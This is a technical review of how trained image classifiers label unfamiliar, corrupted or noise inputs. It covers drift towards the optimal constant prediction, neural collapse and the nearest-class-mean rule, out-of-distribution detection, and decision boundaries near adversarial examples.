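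Across datasets and losses, predictions moved closer to the constant as the unfamiliarity score rose. However, the researchers point out that a test set made up of only one kind of training image would score as unfamiliar because it is easy to tell apart from the whole training set, even though the network might handle it well. Distances from the constant are comparable only between test sets with similar mixes of labels.

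There is less evidence for transformers than for convolutional networks. All the image models were convolutional, and the only transformer classified the Amazon reviews. For that test, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

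### Why unfamiliar features shrink

Each layer multiplies the features it receives, φ, by a table of weights W, adds biases b and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Only the product Wφ depends on the image. Training leads the weights and the features of training images to share a fairly small set of directions, and the features of unfamiliar images align less closely with those directions.

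If a row of weights has length 1 and a feature vector has length 10, their dot product is 8.7 at an angle of 30 degrees but only 0.87 at 85 degrees. A bias of 1 then makes up about a tenth of the sum in the first case and more than half in the second. At 85 degrees, the next layer therefore receives a weaker signal, which may also align poorly with that layer's weights. After several layers, the biases can determine most of the output.

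Kang and colleagues checked the steps separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks:

1. They compared the average squared length of Wφ for corrupted and ordinary images. In the later layers, it fell as the corruption increased.
2. They measured how much of φ lay along the directions to which W responds most strongly. This share also fell.
3. They replaced Wφ with zeros at a late layer and let the remaining biases produce the output. The result closely matched the optimal constant.

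The last step explains why the network defaults to a sensible average instead of an arbitrary answer. The same patterns appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reported that unfamiliar inputs concentrate near a single point in feature space. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that, under ordinary training, the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near the origin rather than spread out along the decision boundaries.

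### What the theory proves

The theory covers a much simpler network than the experiments do. This network has ReLU layers without biases, and it sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps until the network fits every training example. Kang and colleagues use earlier results showing that such training favours small weights, and that in deep, wide networks each layer's weights then respond mainly to a few directions.

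They first prove that, given enough training data, features of familiar inputs keep a minimum average length. Their main theorem then identifies one direction in each layer. If the features of unfamiliar inputs extend at most ε along that direction on average, in any one layer, the average size of the output is at most roughly

C₀ × (ε + C₂^(−1/L) × √((L+1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

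For fixed constants, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound stays near C₀ even when ε is zero. The proof also assumes that each layer lengthens a vector by a factor of at most C₀^(1/L), which already limits the output of L layers to C₀ for an input of length 1. The bound therefore adds little for deep networks. The theorem links shrinking outputs to weights that respond to few directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs become small. The claim that unfamiliar features miss the important directions is also a hypothesis, supported by the measurements above.

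A further result adds a bias to the last layer. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples with the smallest margin. If those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the training set, which the proof does not show, the bias favours the more common class, as the optimal constant does.

### Which class wins when features are short

For a dataset with equally common classes, the optimal constant prediction gives every class the same probability. We can use it to predict how confident the network will be, but not which class it will pick. Kang and colleagues did not analyse which class the network picks either, so we have to work out from the arithmetic what this implies about whether it picks the nearest one.

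In practice, the biases never produce a perfect tie. Suppose they give "frog" a logit 0.1 higher than the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. An image whose features add nothing to the logits then gets 10.9% for "frog" and 9.9% for each of the others. These probabilities are very close to the constant prediction, yet the classifier labels every such image "frog". If the classes are not equally common, the constant prediction itself gives the most common class the highest probability. In the example with 70% cats and 20% dogs, an image's features must raise the dog logit by more than 1.25 relative to the cat logit for "dog" to become more probable than "cat".

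The earlier two-class example shows how this can override proximity once class B has a bias of 0.1. In that example, A has weight vector (2, 0) and mean (1, 0), while B has weight vector (0, 1) and mean (0, 1).

| Feature vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Chosen class | Nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | A, 83% | A |
| (0.045, 0.005) | 0.09 | 0.105 | B, 50.4% | A |

The second vector points in the same direction as the first but is a twentieth as long. It is still closer in angle to A's mean and weight vector than to B's, but the classifier chooses B because of the bias.

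Without biases in the last layer, shrinking a feature vector without changing its direction lowers confidence but keeps the label the same. A moderately corrupted photograph may therefore still get the right class. But without these biases, all the class regions meet at the origin, so a small change to a very short vector can move it into almost any of them, and the label may depend on minor details of the corruption. Biases in earlier layers can also matter, because they can produce a feature vector that favours one class even when the last layer's biases do not. A default class is therefore still possible in Dai's noise experiment, where "bird" led without having the largest last-layer bias.

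*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes an extreme case in transformers that make predictions about rows of a table. For a familiar row, the network's attention mechanism averages information from similar example rows, so different familiar rows get different features. In an idealised model, the attention for a very unfamiliar row does not depend on that row, so the average is the same vector for every such row. All these rows would then get the same class, regardless of which known class each was nearest to. This happens only in the limit where the unfamiliar data has nothing in common with the familiar data.

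*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on images of the digits 0 to 4. The researchers represented each image by how the network's output for it would respond to small changes in the weights. In a two-dimensional plot of these representations, the five trained digits formed separate clusters but the digits 5 to 9 did not, so the network had evidently not organised the new digits by class. An individual 9 could still have lain closest to the 4s, and plots of this kind distort distances.

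### Inputs whose features do not shrink

Kang and colleagues report exceptions for MNIST digits altered to mislead a classifier. The predictions for these digits were further from the constant than those for ordinary digits, and their feature vectors were longer in every layer measured. This is probably because the alterations make the images fit the weights better. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) similarly notes that fooling images can strongly activate a network's filters.

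The other exception, which did not involve an optimiser, was a network that predicted age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards its constant when the researchers blurred the images. As they added more impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the network moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages, and the features in an internal layer grew. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they did not test this. An earlier workshop version of their paper had the more guarded title *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*.

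The drift towards an average prediction may not extend to pure noise either. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly confident about noise images, so its predictions were far from the average. Kang and colleagues observed the drift when they added noise to photographs, but it need not continue until nothing of the photograph is left.

More recent work shows that unfamiliar photographs don't reliably produce short features either. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) argue that earlier reports of this pattern came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In some widely used ImageNet networks, images from outside the ImageNet classes can have longer features than ImageNet's own photographs. Black or single-colour images often do have short features, because they contain little variation for the network to respond to. Feature length also varied much more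 within and between ImageNet classes than a bell-curve model of the features predicts, so a short feature vector doesn't clearly show that an image is unfamiliar.

Some unfamiliar inputs align closely with a few of the directions a network responds to. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports that many get large logits this way, and that setting a few of the most influential feature values to zero sharply lowers the network's confidence on these inputs. Familiar images are less affected because their evidence is spread over more features. In *TAPIOCA* (2026), one layer of a network lengthened the features of nearly familiar inputs by a median factor of 1.22 and those of very unfamiliar inputs by a factor of 8.49, with the stretching of the very unfamiliar inputs almost entirely along a single direction. Weights that respond to few directions can therefore amplify an unfamiliar input as well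 as suppress it.

In most vision transformers, this shrinkage cannot appear at the classifier's input. *GEODE* (2026) explains that these models apply layer normalisation just before the final classifier, which makes the feature vectors of all images about equally long. In a small transformer with 128 features, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) measured an average length of 12.7 after this step, close to √128, or 11.3. The average before normalisation was about 900 and varied much more between training runs. If such a network drifts towards the constant prediction, its final feature vector cannot become shorter, so it must turn towards a direction in which the classes score about equally.

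### Why confidence can both fall and rise

The drift and the theorem that a ReLU network becomes almost certain far from the data can both hold, because the theorem is about scaling an image up. Scaling makes the pixel values larger without changing the image's pattern. Corruption does change the pattern, and it keeps the overall size of the pixel values roughly the same.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. The gap between the highest logit and the next highest is therefore the input's size times a number that depends only on the input's direction. That number measures how well the input's pattern fits the weights. The table uses invented values for a classifier with two classes.

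| Input | Size | Lead per unit of size | Logit lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 1 | 10 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Heavily corrupted photograph | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| The same corrupted photograph, times 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Adversarial example | 1 | 12 | 12 | 99.999% |

Poor alignment keeps confidence low only while the input is small. Unless the alignment is exactly zero, scaling the input up enough makes confidence high. If the classifier has biases, scaling can also change the predicted class, because the biases may determine the corrupted photograph's label at its normal size but not at much larger scales.

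Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently, attributing the drift to bounded softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. They claim divergence only for the outputs of regression networks without normalisation. Normalisation does limit the growth of logits. The softmax argument is less convincing, because Hein and colleagues proved that one probability can still approach 1. Their theorem also holds for inputs with any number of dimensions.

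Ziomek and colleagues offer a more specific reason why dimension might matter. Their proof that outputs can grow without limit uses a training set in which every pair of inputs has a positive cosine similarity. They note that in very high dimensions most pairs are nearly at right angles, so the guarantee would rarely apply. Whether photographs meet the condition depends on preprocessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images can have a negative cosine similarity, and most pairs have a clearly positive one. Subtracting the average pixel value, as many image pipelines do, removes much of this similarity.

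### Making the default answer "abstain"

If a network reverts to its optimal constant, a designer can choose a loss that makes that constant a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that scored a network +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One network learned to predict the reward for each option, and a program chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns on average

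0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the optimal constant is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. A network that falls back on it will abstain. The other network was a standard classifier. Its training never made abstaining the correct answer, so its constant is a mix of the ten classes and it should go on naming one of them.

The researchers compared the reward predictor with the standard classifier on CIFAR-10, the furniture pictures and the sets of 17 living and 26 non-living classes. As images became more unfamiliar, the reward predictor abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. They earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew with unfamiliarity.

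Kang and colleagues also compared the reward predictor with an ideal strategy, which corrected a classifier's confidence using the unfamiliar test images themselves and abstained whenever the expected reward for naming a class was negative. If p is the probability of being right, that reward is p − 4(1 − p), so the ideal strategy abstains when p is below 80%. The reward predictor earned less than the ideal strategy, but the difference was small compared with its lead over the standard classifier.

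That lead shows how much the choice of loss matters, but the standard classifier was a weak baseline. A stricter test would let that classifier abstain when its confidence is below 80%, without giving it access to the unfamiliar images. The researchers say that they aimed to illustrate the effect of the constant, and that better methods probably exist.

Whether the reward predictor abstains also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is c and there are K equally common classes, a blind guess has an average reward of (1 − c(K − 1))/K. With ten classes, this is negative only if c is more than 1/9. At a smaller penalty, the best constant output is a guess, so a network that drifted towards it would still name classes. A constant that favours abstaining also wouldn't help with inputs that produce long feature vectors, such as adversarial examples, because they move the network's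 output away from the constant.

A later study of language models suggests that the default may depend on only part of the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly across all four letters for questions on familiar subjects, but split equally between B and C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions drifted towards 50% B and 50% C rather than the mix of answers in the whole training set.

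In the same study, the reward for abstaining also determined the model's default response to unfamiliar questions. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four answers scored −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on these questions when abstaining scored −3, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0. The researchers explain that a pretrained model can already answer familiar questions, so it learns its default response from the examples it cannot otherwise fit. An image classifier built on a pretrained network might likewise default to the labels of its hardest training images, though the study did not test this.

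## Whether the chosen class has the nearest mean in feature space

None of the researchers who tested noise, scaled or corrupted images reported how often the network chose the class with the nearest mean in feature space. There is some reason to expect a match, because late in training many classifiers' features become arranged so that the last layer and the nearest-class-mean rule almost always choose the same class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this pattern in three network designs on seven standard datasets and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

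### The four parts of neural collapse

If training continues after a network labels every training image correctly, the loss keeps falling. Papyan and colleagues found four changes during this stage. Here C is the number of classes, m_c is the mean feature vector of class c, and g is the global mean, the average feature vector of all training images.

1. The features of each class gather at their class mean, so h approaches m_c for every training image of class c.
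2. The class means spread out evenly around g. They end up equally far from it, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the directions m_c − g approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. Each class weight vector turns to point the same way as m_c − g.
4. The network's choice becomes the choice of the nearest-class-mean rule.

The angle between any two directions is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just under 91 degrees for a hundred. These are the largest angles that every pair can have at once.

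The evidence for the gathering, the even spread and the alignment comes from training images. Papyan and colleagues checked the choice of class on test images by counting how often the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule. The rate of disagreement fell towards zero as training went on. The network had not seen these images before, but they still showed the known classes.

Even for such images, the clusters are looser than for training images. Researchers interviewed in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) said that neural collapse also occurs on test data, "but at a much slower rate". In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) reported that the features of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. They also found that, in some settings, more collapse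 on training images went with worse performance on new ones. The network and the nearest-mean rule can still agree when the clusters are looser, because a feature vector only has to be closer to one class mean than to the others.

### Why the highest score can mean the nearest mean

Write u_c for m_c − g, the direction from the global mean to a class mean. The squared distance from a feature vector h to the mean of class c is then

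|h − m_c|² = |h − g|² − 2 u_c·(h − g) + |u_c|²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too if the means are equally far from g. In that case, the class with the nearest mean is the one with the largest u_c·(h − g), which is also the one whose u_c makes the smallest angle with h − g.

Now suppose that the weight vectors point along the u_c and have equal lengths, so that w_c = λu_c with the same positive λ for every class. The logit is

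w_c·h + b_c = λ u_c·(h − g) + (λ u_c·g + b_c)

If the biases make the last bracket equal for all classes, the class with the largest u_c·(h − g) has the highest logit, and this is the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues derive this nearest-mean rule from the same conditions, equal lengths and matching biases.

This argument applies to any h, even one that is far from every mean or doesn't come from a photograph. In the ideal case, the network would assign even television static to the class with the nearest mean. The argument depends only on the means, weights and biases being exactly right. It doesn't use the tightness of the clusters, although that is the most striking part of neural collapse.

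### How small departures break the link

An example with three classes in a two-dimensional feature space shows what happens when they are slightly wrong. The global mean is at the origin, and the means of classes 1, 2 and 3 are at a distance of 1 from it, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each weight vector equals its class mean, and there are no biases. A feature vector of length 3 at an angle of 62 degrees is 62 degrees from the mean of class 1 and 58 degrees from the mean of class 2, so the mean of class 2 is the nearest.

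| Change to the network | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.59 | Class 2 |
| Weight vector of class 1 made 20% longer | 1.69 | 1.59 | Class 1 |
| Weight vector of class 1 turned 5 degrees towards class 2 | 1.63 | 1.59 | Class 1 |
| Bias of 0.2 added to class 1 | 1.61 | 1.59 | Class 1 |

All four networks label the three class means correctly. If the training features had fully collapsed onto those means, a test on training images would show 100% agreement with the nearest-mean rule in every row. The networks differ only in the gaps between the clusters, where there are no training images.

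The bias matters less as the feature vector gets longer. If the vector is ten times as long, the network with the bias chooses class 2 again, while the other two altered networks still choose class 1. For two classes, the share of long feature vectors on which the network and the rule disagree depends on the angle between w_A − w_B and m_A − m_B. If feature vectors pointed in all directions equally often, that share would be the angle divided by 180 degrees. A cosine of 0.99 between the two differences corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, so the network and the rule would disagree on 4.5% of directions. With a cosine of 0.9, they would disagree on 14%.

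Networks in ordinary use are seldom fully collapsed. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend toward collapse appears in many designs well before training converges, but the complete pattern needs prolonged training. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) scored three networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. On their index for the nearest-mean property, where lower scores are closer to the ideal, an ordinary VGG17 scored 37.5, a ResNet18 31.4 and a small vision transformer 1.0. A claim about the nearest mean may therefore be much more accurate for one network than for another trained on the same images.

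The label can also depend on when training stops. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of up to 30 saved versions of the same network. Predictions varied much more for test images that the final version got wrong than for those it got right. The saved versions came from the last 90% of training, so some were far from neural collapse. Predictions for unfamiliar images may vary in the same way, but the study only used images of known classes.

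### Where unfamiliar images land

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, measured the angle between h − g and the weight vector of the class the network chose. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. On average, its cosine was lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the gap was clear by the 50th pass through the training data. Liu and Qin attribute the gap to training, which pulls only the features of known classes towards the weight vectors. They also found the unfamiliar features closer to the origin, though Müller and Hein found that this isn't true of every network.

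*NECO* (2023) reported a stronger version of this pattern, in which the features of unfamiliar images are nearly at right angles to the space that contains the class means. *BootOOD* (2025) describes this as a strong assumption and instead separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs by the length of their feature vectors.

When an unfamiliar image's features are nearly at right angles to every class, the nearest class mean can be only slightly nearer than the next. Suppose each class mean is 10 units from g, and the image's feature vector is also 10 units from g. If its cosine is 0.11 with the best-matching class and 0.10 with the next, the distances to the two means are 13.34 and 13.42. They differ by less than 1%, and both means are further away than g. A familiar photograph with a cosine of 0.95 would be only 3.2 units from its class mean. In such a near tie, the classifier would choose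 the second-nearest class if that class's weight vector were 20% longer than the others.

Liu and Qin looked only at the weight vector of the chosen class, so we can't tell from their measurements whether another class was closer. They report that classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger regions, and this kind of inequality would cause mismatches between the chosen class and the nearest one.

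Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, came closer to a direct test, using adversarial examples. They trained a VGG11 and a ResNet18 for 400 passes through CIFAR-10, long enough to reach neural collapse, then changed each colour value of the training images by at most 8/255 to make the networks misclassify them. The altered images that a network assigned to a given class had a mean feature vector that pointed in almost the same direction as that class's original mean but differed in length. Su and colleagues call this shift "cluster leaping". The new clusters were much looser than the original ones. Random noise of the same size hardly disturbed the original clusters.

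These angles describe averages over many images, which can align much better than any single image does, as in the earlier two-class noise calculation. Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole leap, since the search pushes each image in a chosen direction. But an average angle doesn't show how many individual images were nearest to the named class's mean.

Su and colleagues define a matching rate, the share of images for which the network's label is the class with the nearest mean, using means from the original training images. They use it mainly to study earlier layers, where the nearest class can differ from the network's label. Choosing the class with the nearest mean in the early layers gave the true class for about 40% of the adversarial examples, although the complete network misclassified nearly all of them. A claim about the nearest mean therefore has to specify the layer as well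 as the distance measure.

No one seems to have published a matching rate for noise images, fooling images or any other wholly synthetic images. Later work on collapse tends to measure other things. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) tracks eight quantities related to collapse but omits the nearest-mean property because it follows from the geometry rather than measuring it. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) observes that earlier studies concentrated on class averages, and extends the alignment property to individual images to analyse errors on shifted data. Measuring the matching rate for noise images would require only a trained network, its class means and a set of those images.

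### Photographs of objects that are not on the list

Photographs of objects outside a classifier's classes offer a comparison with synthetic images, since people can judge what the objects resemble. Dai found that a classifier did not assign such photographs randomly to its classes, contrary to Dai's expectation. The table shows how a ResNet18 trained only on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs labelled the dataset's other eight classes. It correctly labelled 92.7% of new cat and dog photographs.

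| Images | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Deer | 59.1% | 40.9% |
| Birds | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| Trucks | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Cars | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Frogs | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Planes | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| Ships | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 0% |

The network labelled horses and deer "dog" most often. They resemble dogs both visually, with similar legs and muzzles, and semantically, as mammals. The rest of the order has little to do with meaning. Trucks are no closer in meaning to dogs than ships are, yet the network labelled trucks "dog" almost four times as often. The background may matter, since many planes and ships appear against plain sky or water, but Dai did not test this.

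Dai's optimised images help show which features the networks were comparing. When Dai altered pictures to raise the "dog" logit of the cat-and-dog network, many dog heads appeared. In a network trained on planes and dogs, the same procedure produced a dog with a body and legs. Dai's explanation is that cats and dogs have similar bodies, so only the head helps tell them apart, whereas almost any part of a dog distinguishes it from a plane. A network therefore compares an unlisted object with the features that separated the listed classes, and these change with the list. If the plane-and-dog network responded to bodies and legs, it makes sense that it labelled most horses "dog".

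A network is likely to mistake an unfamiliar object for a semantically related class when the two share visible features that it already uses to separate its classes. Otherwise, it may choose a class that is only visually similar, or a default class. In Bendale and Boult's examples, a fish labeled "hammerhead" was related to its label, but rocks labeled "baseball" were not.

Neural collapse should weaken one source of semantic errors, the closeness of related classes' means. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, the mean for cats is 96 degrees from the means for both dogs and trucks, so the arrangement of the means doesn't show which classes are related. An animal outside the ten classes can still get an animal label, but only because of its own features.

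### Networks that become nearest-mean classifiers in pixel space

Researchers have derived a rule close to the nearest-class-mean rule from the training process itself in one setting, but for pixels rather than learned features. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images with random noise with a fixed probability, kept the labels correct, and tested the networks on clean images. With 80% of the pixels replaced, small networks still labelled about 70% or more of the test images correctly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

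To explain this, they analysed infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained on squared error. For such a network, a known formula gives each output as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how strongly the images overlap. If the training images are pure noise, they are interchangeable and the network has no basis for preferring a class. When a small fraction 1 − p of each image survives, the overlap between a test image and each training image shifts slightly, in proportion to the overlap of the clean versions. Adding up these shifts within a class gives the test image's dot product with the class average. To a first approximation, the network chooses the class i with the largest

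x·(m_i − m)

where x is the test image, m_i is the average clean training image of class i, and m is the average over all classes. The number of layers and the choice of activation function affect only a factor shared by all the classes. The output also has a random part that differs between classes and comes from the particular noise in the training set.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this a nearest-class-mean rule, but strictly speaking it compares dot products. The nearest mean by straight-line distance also depends on −½|m_i|², so the two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the class averages m_i have equal lengths. The researchers give every image vector the same length, but the average of a varied class is still shorter than that of a uniform one.

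The shared factor is never negative if the images have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1. Otherwise it can be negative, and the network then chooses the class whose mean fits worst.

The researchers checked the formula on networks with 2,048 units per layer. With 97% of the pixels replaced, the outputs, averaged over many training runs, matched the formula almost exactly after they fitted two constants. The outputs began to deviate from the formula when less than about 90% of the pixels were replaced. The theory also predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio of the output grows in proportion to the number of training images times the number of pixels. This would give a slope of 1 on a logarithmic plot, and they measured 1.03.

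All of this depends on corruption during training, so it doesn't describe the situation Kang and colleagues studied, in which a network trained on clean photographs receives a corrupted one. Tahmassebpur and colleagues also didn't test images that belong to no class. A pure noise image would have a dot product near zero with every m_i − m, so the random part of the output could easily determine its label, even in a network that otherwise follows the rule.

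### Whether stronger collapse separates unfamiliar images

Known classes form tighter clusters as a network collapses, which might make unfamiliar images stand out more clearly. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG17 and found that more collapsed layers were better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, with a correlation of 0.77. More collapsed layers were also worse starting points for learning new classes, with a correlation of −0.60.

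They then designed a network to do both jobs. A penalty keeps the features in the main part of the network spread out, and two extra layers, whose weights are fixed in the evenly spread arrangement, encourage collapse just before the classifier. The table compares this network with one trained in the ordinary way. Cluster spread measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, and the last two columns show the share of unfamiliar images that passed a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones.

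| Network | Cluster spread, ordinary | Cluster spread, new design | Accepted, ordinary | Accepted, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 2.47 | 2.75 | 90.2% | 83.2% |

In the transformer, detection improved even though the clusters became slightly looser, so collapse can't explain all of the gain. Even the best design accepted nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

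Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, got the opposite result by adding a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class centre. This made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images, which included house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and Gaussian noise. The chance of ranking a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. However, the last stage of Ray's detector had trained on other images of house numbers.

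*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) raises a more substantial objection. It examines networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. When every training image is a slide, the features that distinguish slides from other pictures don't help to tell the classes apart, so training doesn't favor keeping them. On six of eight datasets, the effective number of directions in which the features varied was about the same as the number of classes. A picture from an entirely different source can then land among the known classes in feature space, because the features barely vary in the directions that would have separated it from them.

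Yang and colleagues restored some of those directions by training the networks to reproduce part of the features of DINOv2, a model trained on varied images. The effective number of directions rose in 39 of 40 comparisons. With the 95% threshold, the share of images from other sources accepted by a detector based on distance to the nearest training features fell by about 13 percentage points, averaged over the datasets.

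The two papers also disagree about an earlier study by Haas and colleagues. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that inducing collapse helps detection, while Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection. The newer results may still be compatible. Harun and colleagues trained on a hundred varied ImageNet classes, and the features that separate these classes can also distinguish many unfamiliar images from them. Features that separate one type of tissue from another are less likely to do so.

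Varied training images don't remove the problem completely. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with MNIST digits, which look nothing like its photographs. With the same threshold, a detector based on distance to nearby training features accepted 31.3% of the digits as familiar. This fell to 2.3% when they measured distances separately in the main directions, which contain most of the differences between classes, and in the remaining directions, where familiar features vary very little. Softmax confidence accepted only 2.8%, so the distance measure was what missed the digits. For photographs with added sensor noise, measuring the distances separately raised the chance of ranking a familiar image above an unfamiliar one from 79.7% to 94.9%.

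The leftover directions help to recognise an unfamiliar image, but they have no effect on which class mean is nearest. Split h − g into a part p that lies in the space of the class means and a part r at right angles to it. Then

|h − m_c|² = |p − u_c|² + |r|²

and |r|² is the same for every class. An image can move as far as it likes along r, away from all the means at once, without changing which of them is the nearest.

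## Measurements of decision boundaries and class regions

An image's label depends on which side of each decision boundary it lies on, so the most direct way to study how a classifier assigns classes is to locate the boundaries. Researchers do this by changing an image until its label changes. Most start from real photographs or digits, which are usually very close to a boundary, but a few have traced class regions out to noise and other images unlike the training data.

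### Why boundaries lie close to real images

An adversarial example is a real image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Early researchers attributed these errors to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the main cause is the networks' largely linear behavior, since even a classifier with no hidden layers has the same weakness.

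As with the single step from noise, tiny changes to an image's n pixel values that all raise one wrong class's logit relative to the correct one shift it about 0.8√n times as far as random changes of the same size. That factor is 22 for an MNIST digit and about 310 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks by treating them as roughly linear around each image. Their fast gradient sign method raises or lowers each pixel value by a small amount ε, whichever would increase the training loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, softmax regression mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Shifting each colour value by about one brightness level was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph.

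An image altered to change a classifier's answer need not look any more like its new class. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the most damaging change shifts each pixel according to the sign of its weight. People can't readily see how the resulting pattern relates to either digit, but adding it to the images raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested how well a linear approximation finds the boundary. They trained a small network to separate ships from airplanes, using 200 numbers computed from each picture instead of its pixels, and searched for the closest boundary point to each image. The approximation underestimated the distance to that point by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary, and by 20 or more for some further away. The direction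 it gave was more useful. When they followed that direction until the label changed, they travelled on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest point they had found, although for 7% of images the search left the range of valid pictures first.

### Which wrong class the classifier names

For a classifier without hidden layers, the distance from an image to the boundary with class k is

(lead of the current class over k) / |w − w_k|

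where w and w_k are the weight vectors of the two classes. Suppose the current class leads class B by 2 and class C by 3, and the weight differences have lengths 1 and 2. The boundary with B is then 2 units away and the boundary with C only 1.5, so the smallest change that alters the label produces C, even though B has the second-highest score. This gives "nearest" another exact meaning, but it can only rank the classes an image does not have. An image is at distance zero from the region it is already in.

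If this closeness were specific to one network, other models would choose unrelated wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models. The table covers digits that the maxout network mislabelled. Its middle column can be calculated from the other two, because any model that agrees with the maxout network's wrong class has also made a mistake.

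| Second model | Chose the maxout network's wrong class | Also made a mistake | Chose the same wrong class when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | about 65% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | about 29% | 54.3% |

Two models that picked at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. A deep network and a model with no hidden layers agreed 84.6% of the time, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit quirks of each network. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Their weights would then point in similar directions, so a change that lines up with one model's weights would also line up with another's.

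A second experiment, which averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts, supports this. The averaged prediction was wrong for 87.9% of digits altered to cause errors in just one of the networks, compared with 91.1% of digits altered to cause errors in all twelve together.

The RBF network's results fit the hypothesis less well. This distance-based model still gave the correct digit for about 70% of the images that fooled the maxout network. When it was wrong, its answer matched the maxout network's 54.3% of the time and softmax regression's 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. But some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy for any method to confuse, which would also raise agreement. The experiment did not separate the two causes, and the researchers say their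 hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

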